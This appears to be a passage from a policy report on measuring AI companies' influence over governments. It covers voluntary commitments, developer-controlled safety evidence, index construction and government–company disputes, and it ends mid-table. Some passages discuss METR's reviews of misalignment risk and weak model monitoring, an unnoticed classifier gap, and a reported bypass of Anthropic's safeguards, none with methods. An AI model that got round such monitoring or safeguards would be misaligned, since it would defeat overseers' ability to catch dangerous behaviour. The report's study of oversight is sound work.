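Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

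### What happened to the 2023 commitments

The White House obtained similar promises in 2023 and 2024, when sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments on product safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether the companies kept them, using 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the commitments. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

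The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest with 13% (four points). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%.

The sixteen companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy. Their average score was 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned about eight of a possible fifteen points, and the other eleven companies earned none.

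Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models and had good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect. High scores are uncertain too, because a company could earn a point by describing a practice well, and nobody checked whether it followed the description. The study also doesn't show whether the promises changed anything, since some companies may have intended to do these things anyway.

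The main finding for measuring company power is that the White House created no mechanism for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they had done. For the 2026 accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

### When the developer controls the evidence

A regulator who relies on a developer's tests can be misled without any false statement. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a good test exposes a dangerous model 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the regulator always sees the result, a clean one cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%:

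(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose the developer withholds half of the bad results and publishes clean results from easier tests instead. Dangerous models then get a clean report 60% of the time, and the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous rises to about 6%. If the developer replaces every bad result, the regulator learns nothing from a clean report, and the chance stays at 10%.

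Segal warns that governments may be surprised by breakthroughs or unaware of weaknesses because developers know so much more than they do. Developers sometimes miss weaknesses too. Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders learned of the gap only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

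### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closer than most outsiders to checking such evidence. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" in its previous report.

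Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that appeared in the internal version of the report, but not the public one, led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

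METR wrote this review from the internal report alone, without running its own tests. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. The company removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology in response to feedback. But if companies can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones they allow and cannot know how many they blocked.

METR's access has varied a great deal within one year:

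| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Evidence on AI agents used inside the companies | Some redactions; METR stated where they mattered to its conclusions |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Right to veto and redact, which Anthropic did not use |
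| Review of risks from automated research, November | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Right to redact non-public information; METR could disclose whether Anthropic did so |
| Six METR staff working inside Anthropic, from October | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the pilot, and 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) describes the arrangement for the six staff.

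Better access led to a more critical finding in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same risk. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, so outside criticism can alter what a company publishes.

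Anthropic chose to give METR access and could presumably end the arrangement. METR therefore depends on the company in Emerson's sense, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism, although these reviews did criticise Anthropic. A developer that publishes little gives reviewers less to criticise, so the criticism is not a sign that Anthropic controls evidence more tightly than its rivals.

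### When expertise becomes capture

Companies can reply that they belong on standards committees because they have the knowledge. Few people outside these companies have trained a frontier model, and a committee without such people might demand tests that don't work. Consumer groups and small firms also benefit from standards that engineers can apply.

The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intentionally acted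 to bring this about.

The numbers on JTC 21 show that companies were heavily represented, and the interviews suggest that some wanted lighter standards, but by this test that evidence does not establish capture. Nobody has yet compared the committee's texts with what the public interest would require, and doing so would be hard because people disagree about how much bias or risk is acceptable.

Companies can capture regulators without demanding anything of them. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The interviews show what experts believe happens, not how often it happens, but these channels match those that the work of Bachrach, Baratz and Lukes suggests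 looking for.

Banking provides firmer evidence on what happens when regulators rely on a company's own measurements. After 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and riskier loans required more capital. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that the banks' models predicted too few defaults. The banks charged higher interest on the same loans, which suggests they knew the true risk.

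Aviation shows the danger of letting a company control the safety evidence for its own product. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Delegation made sense because Boeing's engineers knew the plane best, but the regulator could no longer detect what it had not been told. Boeing made the plane's automatic flight-control software more powerful during development, and key officials did not know this when they approved it. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and American authorities then grounded the plane for 20 months.

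A government can use companies' expertise more safely if it has enough of its own to check them. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and its staff test frontier models themselves. In Emerson's terms, the institute gives ministers an alternative source of evidence, though it still needs developers to provide the models.

### Measuring influence over standards and evidence

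The simplest indicator is the share of standards committee seats that companies hold, counted by who pays each member rather than by country. JTC 21's range of 38% to 55% would narrow if consultants had to name their clients. A better indicator is the share of the final text that began as a company's proposal. In 2013, the LobbyPlag project compared lobbyists' papers with amendments to the EU's data protection law and found that members of the European Parliament had copied some passages word for word. Researchers could do the same for the code of practice, whose drafts are public, but not for JTC 21's working-group proposals while they remain confidential. Copied wording does not show that a provision is bad, so someone would still have to judge whether it weakened the rule.

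Researchers could gauge a developer's control of safety evidence by calculating the share of the tests behind a safety claim that outsiders ran. If a developer's report rests on 40 tests and outsiders ran ten of them, the share is 25%. If the developer could have vetoed publication of six of those ten, only four were fully independent, and the share falls to 10%. A developer could raise the figure by commissioning many trivial tests from outsiders, so the count should cover only tests of the most serious risks.

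The delay between a developer's first internal use of a model and its disclosure of that model measures how long officials and the public are unaware of it. Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and existed by 15 July. The report appeared on 14 August, so the delay was at least 30 days. METR's review of the report's automated research section followed on 5 November, 113 days after the July date. Developers now release models so quickly that a newer one may well be in use before outsiders finish assessing the old one.

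The delay can be measured only for models that a company eventually discloses. A developer that announces one model after a month and never mentions three others would appear to have a delay of one month. Officials could correct for this if developers had to report internal models on a fixed schedule. California's SB 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

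## Combining the indicators into an index

Meta spends the most on lobbying, Google owns the most AI compute, and Ukraine's army depends on SpaceX. The company that appears most powerful therefore varies by indicator. A composite index would combine the indicators into one score per company.

There is an old dispute over whether combining indicators into an index is better than reporting them separately. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two camps. Aggregators think a single number can capture something real and that it attracts attention from the press and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

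### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, set out a detailed plan for measuring power in AI. They treat power as a relation between two actors, in which one actor's wishes shift the other's actions or inclinations in the direction the first wants. They therefore think it futile to look for a single number for a company's total power over governments, organisations and individuals.

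Instead, they describe actor A's power over actor B as a vector, an ordered list of separate entries:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

A vector can represent one actor's power over another, with components for the parts of power that Dahl and Harsanyi distinguished, such as its bases, means and scope. For the technology sector's power over a government, the bases include money and AI expertise, the means include shaping the science and law of AI, and the scope includes the government passing laws that suit the industry. The government's power over the sector is a separate vector.

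Kim and colleagues describe the last entry, the cost to B, in one place as the cost of complying with A's demand and in another as the cost of refusing it. Anyone filling in the entry has to choose one, because the two costs have opposite effects. A regulator that would lose a lot by complying is more likely to resist, while one that would lose a lot by refusing is more likely to give in.

The plan covers four groups of actors:

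| Group | Who belongs to it | Example of its power |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | Scholars in computer science, ethics and other fields | Trains the researchers whom companies hire |
| Civil society | The public, interest groups and non-governmental organisations | Audits AI systems and challenges them in court |
| Technology sector | Companies and start-ups, including their executives and experts | Funds university research and controls access to the best models |
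| Governments | Officials who regulate, buy or fund AI | Pass laws and set standards |

Four groups have twelve one-way relations, so at six entries per relation the index would need 72 entries. It would still be too coarse for studying oversight, because Nvidia and OpenAI would be in the same group. Kim and colleagues suggest that a final version could split the sector into, for example, ten separate actors. With ten companies and ten governments, measuring only the companies' power over the governments would take 600 entries.

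The paper presents a design for the index but no scores, and its authors do not appear to have published any since. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) reports pilot results for AI providers, but its index measures how far the people affected by AI can shape it. A low score might mean that a company ignores outsiders, but it would not show that the company could defy a regulator.

### Letting experts choose the indicators

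Kim and colleagues want a panel to choose the indicators by the Delphi method. Experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers stop changing. The panel would include people from all four groups. The answers are anonymous because a well-known company researcher might otherwise intimidate someone from a small charity.

Large Delphi studies of AI are feasible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks and, on average, gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that such figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated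 frequencies. A panel choosing indicators would have a harder task because it would have to agree on things that can be measured.

Anonymity could also hide conflicts of interest. Some panellists would work for the companies that the index measures, and they would have a reason to prefer indicators that make their employer look harmless. Influence is already hard to trace in the European standards committee JTC 21, where members' identities are confidential. The organisers could reduce the problem by publishing how support for each indicator differed between the four groups, without naming anyone.

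### Putting different units on one scale

The OECD handbook divides building an index into ten steps, and Kim and colleagues concentrate on the first, the theory. Several later steps can change which company ranks highest.

Normalisation converts dollars, chips and days to a common scale. A popular method gives the lowest value a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1:

score = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

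Among the five developers whose compute use Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and SpaceXAI the least, at 0.62 million. On a scale from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest, Anthropic's 1.19 million scores 0.51. Adding a small developer with 0.1 million to the index would raise Anthropic's score to 0.66, even though its compute use had not changed.

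*Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025), an index that compares AI development in the United States and Chinese regions, avoids this by fixing the end points in advance. With end points of zero and 2 million, Anthropic would score 0.60 whoever else was in the index. But developers' compute grows so fast that several would soon pass the upper end point, and the designers would have to raise it.

Missing data can do more damage. The handbook gives the example of rich households, which are less likely to report their income, and warns that no statistical test can detect this kind of gap. A company that hides the most from regulators would likewise leave the most blanks, and filling them with the industry average would make it look ordinary.

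### Weights and averages

The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. If an index has three indicators of infrastructure and one of dependence, equal weights give infrastructure three quarters of the total. Using a statistical method to set the weights doesn't solve this. Principal components analysis, for example, gives little weight to an indicator that is uncorrelated with the others, even if it adds information that they lack.

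The handbook tests several methods on a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement. South Korea ranks fifth when all eight indicators count equally. It ranks second when the weights come from judging which indicator in each pair matters more, because technology exports and university enrolment then get almost half the weight.

The same thing can happen with only two companies and two indicators. Suppose company A scores 0.9 for control of infrastructure and 0.2 for governments' dependence on it, and company B scores 0.5 for both.

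| Method | Company A | Company B | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| Weights of 0.3 for infrastructure and 0.7 for dependence | 0.41 | 0.50 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root, which for A gives √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42. Among sets of scores with the same ordinary average, it is lower for those that are uneven. In the handbook's example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and a country that scores 6 on everything both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

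The better average depends on how power works. If infrastructure gives a company influence even over governments that don't depend on it, adding the scores makes sense. If infrastructure matters only because it makes governments dependent, as Emerson's theory suggests, multiplying them fits better. But multiplying gives a company zero overall if it scores zero on any indicator, so a chipmaker that did no lobbying would appear to have no power.

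A high infrastructure score should not always count in a company's favour, because data centres can also expose the company to pressure from the government that controls their sites.

Sensitivity analysis recalculates an index under other reasonable choices to show how much the results depend on them. A comes first whenever infrastructure gets more than about 43% of the weight with ordinary averages, or more than 61% with geometric averages. If every possible weight were equally plausible, A would come first 57% of the time with ordinary averages and 39% of the time with geometric averages. The designers should then report that the data do not determine the order.

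Some indices are less sensitive to the choice of weights. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) scores the legal powers that governments have over misinformation, with weights that run from 1 for ordering a correction to 5 for imprisonment. Equal weights produced the same overall pattern across regions, though the report warns against reading the index as a precise ranking. Regional averages also smooth out changes in individual countries' scores, whereas a list of six AI companies would show each company's score without averaging.

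Adding up ranks instead of scores creates a different problem, because removing one company can change the order of the others. In another of the handbook's examples, seven indicators rank four countries, and a country earns three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Countries a, b, c and d get 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. If the designers drop d and rank the remaining three, with two points for each first place and one for each second, the order reverses, and c gets 8 points, b gets 7 and a gets 6. In an index of AI companies, the leader could likewise fall to last place because the weakest company went bankrupt.

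### Baldwin's objection

Better weights would not answer the political scientist David Baldwin's objection, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), that resources which give an actor power in one matter may be useless or harmful in another. Nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would certainly lose. Baldwin thought that when a strong country fails to get its way, it may have had the wrong resources for that matter, though people often say it used its resources badly.

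Economists can add the value of cars to the value of haircuts because both have a price in money. Politics has no equivalent of money, and Baldwin regarded this as a fact about the world that no method could change. An average of an AI company's power may therefore not describe any of its actual relations. Nvidia's chips matter a great deal when Washington decides on export rules and very little in a dispute with a European privacy regulator.

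Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, makes the same objection to indices that rank countries. When Nigeria's statisticians revised their method in 2014, the country's measured GDP rose by 89%. Several formulas for national power would have nearly doubled Nigeria's score as a result. Kitchen thinks combining indicators works best within one area, especially in economics, finance and technology, where the parts have prices. By that standard, an index that combines several measures of compute is easier to defend than one that adds compute to lobbying.

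Kim and colleagues accept much of this. They respond that users can compare two companies' profiles part by part, although they also leave open the option of adding the parts up. In the worked example, comparing the parts shows that A leads on infrastructure and B on dependence, but it doesn't produce an overall winner.

Such comparisons will often be inconclusive. If the six entries in two companies' vectors were unrelated, the chance that one company led on all six would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Real entries probably move together somewhat, so one company should lead on all six more often than that. Baldwin also accepted that rough rankings can be useful within a single issue. A ranking of companies by their power over American rules on model testing would be much easier to justify than a ranking by power in general.

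### A dashboard with warning thresholds

A dashboard shows each indicator separately and gives each one a threshold at which someone should act. The handbook's version uses five shades, from well below average to well above. Finland ranks first in the technology index but is in the lowest band for patents, which can't be seen from its total score.

A dashboard for AI companies might look like this, with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

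| Indicator | Latest figure | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Largest owner's share of AI compute | Google, about 25% at the end of 2025 | 33% |
| Largest value added as a share of world output | Nvidia, below 0.3% | 1% |
| Time between a model's first internal use and its disclosure | At least 30 days for Anthropic's Model 2 | 90 days |
| Time an essential public service needs to replace its AI supplier | Rarely known | 180 days |

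A missing figure should also trigger a warning, because a ministry that doesn't know how long it would take to replace its supplier has probably not prepared to do so.

Thresholds are judgements too, and they discard information. If the threshold is 20% above average, a value 25% above average counts the same as one 300% above. Companies can also aim to stay just below a threshold, as the factories in Gujarat did on paper. Barnett's ratings of how reversible different changes are suggest setting thresholds low for societal dependence, which is hard to undo, and higher for lobbying.

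Kitchen warns that dashboards can also give false clarity, and that officials may start to pursue the metric instead of what it measures. A dashboard doesn't remove the need for weights either. If two indicators cross their thresholds in the same month and the regulator has staff to investigate only one, it must still decide which matters more.

### Questions that forecasters could answer

Warnings are more useful if they come before a company crosses a threshold, which requires forecasts. When CFR, the think tank that published Segal's article, surveyed 350 experts about the future of AI, one of their main fears was that AI developers would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Forecasters cannot put a useful probability on that fear as it stands, because people would disagree afterwards about whether it had come true. They need a defined quantity, a public source, a date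 and a rule for settling the question. Two examples:

- **Will any company own more than 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027?** The quantity is Epoch AI's central estimate in H100-equivalents, as its website shows it on 30 June 2028. Later revisions do not count. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the figure, the question is void.
- **Will OpenAI or Anthropic be on the European supervisors' list of critical technology providers for finance on 31 December 2027?** The source is the list that the supervisors publish under DORA. The answer is yes if the list names either company or one of its subsidiaries. A cloud provider that resells their models does not count.

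The answers would still need interpretation. A yes to the second question would be evidence that banks depended on the developer, but it would also mean the developer was under closer supervision.

Forecasts with clear rules can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

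Researchers could use these scores to test the indicators. They could ask two groups of forecasters whether a regulator will enforce a particular rule, and give only one group the indicator of how much the government depends on the company. If that group's forecasts were no better than the other's over many such questions, the indicator would add little to what forecasters already knew.

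## Which indicators predicted the outcome when governments confronted companies

Forecasting questions take years to settle. Past disputes between governments and technology companies are a quicker way to test an indicator, because most of their outcomes are known. If an indicator measures the capacity to resist oversight, companies that scored higher on it before a dispute should have done better in the dispute.

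### Setting up the test

For each dispute, a researcher needs to know the value of every indicator just before the dispute began, what the government demanded, what the company did, and how the dispute ended. Ten disputes since 2020, involving six companies, are clear enough to use.

With only ten outcomes and many possible explanations, an indicator may fit well by chance. If someone tests eleven yes-or-no indicators that are each no better than a coin toss, each has a 5.5% chance of matching at least eight of the ten outcomes, but there is about a 46% chance that at least one of them will.

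The sample also contains only public disputes, so it leaves out companies that got their way quietly, as some did when the EU delayed its requirements for high-risk AI. Nobody rated these companies before the disputes began, so the ratings below can suggest an explanation but can't confirm one.

The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI is not among the ten because it has no outcome yet. The commission confirmed in October that it had sent both companies subpoenas, according to "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (CBS News, October 2026).

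### Ant Group and Alibaba in China

In autumn 2020 Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, was days from the largest stock market listing in history. It expected to raise about $34 billion at a valuation of more than $300 billion. Alibaba, the online shopping company that owned a third of Ant, was worth about $840 billion. Alipay had more than a billion users, and Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan ($250 billion) of consumer loans, nearly all with other lenders' money.

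On 24 October 2020 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, accused regulators of stifling innovation and compared Chinese banks to pawnshops in a speech. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma, and officials published draft rules that would make online lenders provide at least 30% of the money in joint loans. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing the next day. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform, and Ant agreed to restructure under the central bank's supervision. Neither company fought these decisions in court, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

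These companies would have rated as powerful on almost every indicator. The regulators had a reasonable concern, since banks carried most of the risk on loans that Ant chose. But they acted nine days after Ma's speech, which suggests that they also wanted to punish him.

### Payment for news in Australia and Canada

In 2020, Australia's government proposed making Google and Facebook (now Meta) pay publishers for news. If a platform and a publisher couldn't agree on a price, each would make a final offer and an arbitrator would choose one of the two offers. The rules would apply only to platforms that the treasurer designated.

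In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, where it handled about 95% of searches. According to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current events, Google also used its own services to lobby Australians against the law. Microsoft told the prime minister that its search engine, Bing, could fill the gap. Google then signed contracts with large publishers and stayed.

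Facebook blocked all news in Australia on 18 February. The block also removed pages of health departments, emergency services and charities, days before the country began vaccinating people against COVID-19. Facebook called this a mistake and began restoring the government and health pages the same day. After five days the government agreed to amend the bill so that the treasurer had to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before designating it, and Facebook restored news.

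Both companies paid publishers, but no treasurer had designated a platform by the end of 2025, so the arbitration rules had never bound anyone. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. The companies had accepted a few years of payments and avoided arbitration, under which they would have lost control of the price.

Canada passed a similar law in June 2023. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there that August and had not restored it by the end of 2025. Google threatened to remove links to Canadian news, then settled in November 2023 for C$100 million a year. The government had estimated that its draft rules would cost Google C$172 million.

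Google and Meta faced the same Canadian law at the same time, and Google was worth about twice as much. Google paid and Meta did not, probably because losing news would have hurt Google more. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, while a search engine that can't show news is worse at its main job.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best documented because it reached two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce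 them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

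On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its affiliates. Or the Pentagon might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, but required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

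The Pentagon's dependence on Claude seemed to give Anthropic a strong position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that insiders thought rival models could take months to come close to Claude in warfare. The insiders also expected the designation to cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in the coming years. In April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

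The Pentagon still stopped using Anthropic's tools, and the move took a little over seven months, which is evidence of how long a large and determined customer needs to leave. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, as estimating on 10 September that the transition was about 90% complete. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools by 5 October.

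Michael said soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, whose Maven software had used Claude to analyse intelligence, said replacing Claude had not hampered operations (Belfiore (2026), *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both had reasons to describe the switch as painless. Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon now uses several, so no developer is likely to have as strong a position there soon as Anthropic did.

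Anthropic had sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

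On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that unpredictable AI and a lack of trust in the vendor could be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

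Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would leave companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

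Anthropic kept both of its limits at a cost it could bear. Its contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 1% of its revenue at the start of the dispute. The wider ban could have cost far more, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. But investors' valuation of the company rose from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion in November. Anthropic showed that it could refuse the government's demand, but it did not get the Pentagon to change its policy on lawful uses.

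### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Four months after that refusal, Anthropic gave way to the same administration within hours. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Amodei a letter imposing export controls on the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal.

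The immediate cause was a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Amazon told the Treasury secretary that it had found a way around the models' safeguards. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. The White House had also threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)).

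According to Stan (2026) in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic called the action disproportionate. The company still sent engineers to Washington. The National Security Agency and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rejected its first fixes, and it made more. The models came back on 1 July. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation that day at roughly $1 trillion, more than twice its valuation when the company refused the Pentagon.

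OpenAI also had to hold back its latest model while it talked to officials. By July, both OpenAI and Anthropic had government approval for their newest models before wide release. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) said this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on whether one company could become too strong for any coalition to check, argues that Anthropic prevailed in its disputes with the government largely because its technology was indispensable. The White House's change of mind about Mythos supports this, but the Pentagon's departure and the June shutdown count against it. The evidence better supports the essay's point about coalitions, since OpenAI and xAI took over the military work and one of Anthropic's own partners raised the alarm in June.

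### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, slower versions of its best chips that stayed just within the limits. The government tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use.

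Jensen Huang lobbied Trump in person. The administration reversed its position in July and allowed the better H200 chip that December, each time in exchange for a share of the revenue. Nvidia used product design to weaken the rules and Huang's access to Trump to reverse them, without suing or defying anyone.

By then the Chinese government was obstructing Nvidia's sales in China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, and in October Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. When the US government allowed sales of the H200 to China, Chinese customs officials at first held up shipments.

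Nvidia was worth $2.7 trillion when it faced the US government in April 2025 and $4.3 trillion when the Chinese government turned against it in July. Its chips were better than anything China could make, but Chinese officials wanted Huawei and other domestic companies to grow, so losing Nvidia's chips served one of their goals. Being hard to replace does little for a company when a government has already decided to pay for a replacement.

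### Grok in Britain and the European Union

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in AI model, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. Two days later, X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

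Elon Musk, the owner of X, accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. American officials had backed X in an earlier dispute, banning a former European commissioner and four others from entering the United States after the EU fined the network €120 million in December. But X changed the product before either investigation reached a decision, although journalists found that the separate Grok app still made such images.

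### Comparing the indicators with the results

In the table, "failed" means the company complied or could not stop the government, "bargained" means it won better terms, and "held out" means it refused and bore the consequences. Infrastructure control and the two kinds of dependence describe the company's position in the country concerned.

| Dispute | Market value beforehand | Infrastructure control | Government dependence | Economic dependence | Recorded political spending | Role in writing the rules | Result |
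|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Alibaba, China, 2020 | $840 billion (Alibaba) | High | Medium | High | No record | Little | Failed |
| Google, Australia, 2021 | $1.3 trillion | High | Low | Low | No record | Little | Bargained |
| Meta, Australia, 2021 | $780 billion | Medium | Low | Low | No record | Little | Bargained |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | $1.5 trillion | High | Low | Low | No record | Little | Bargained |
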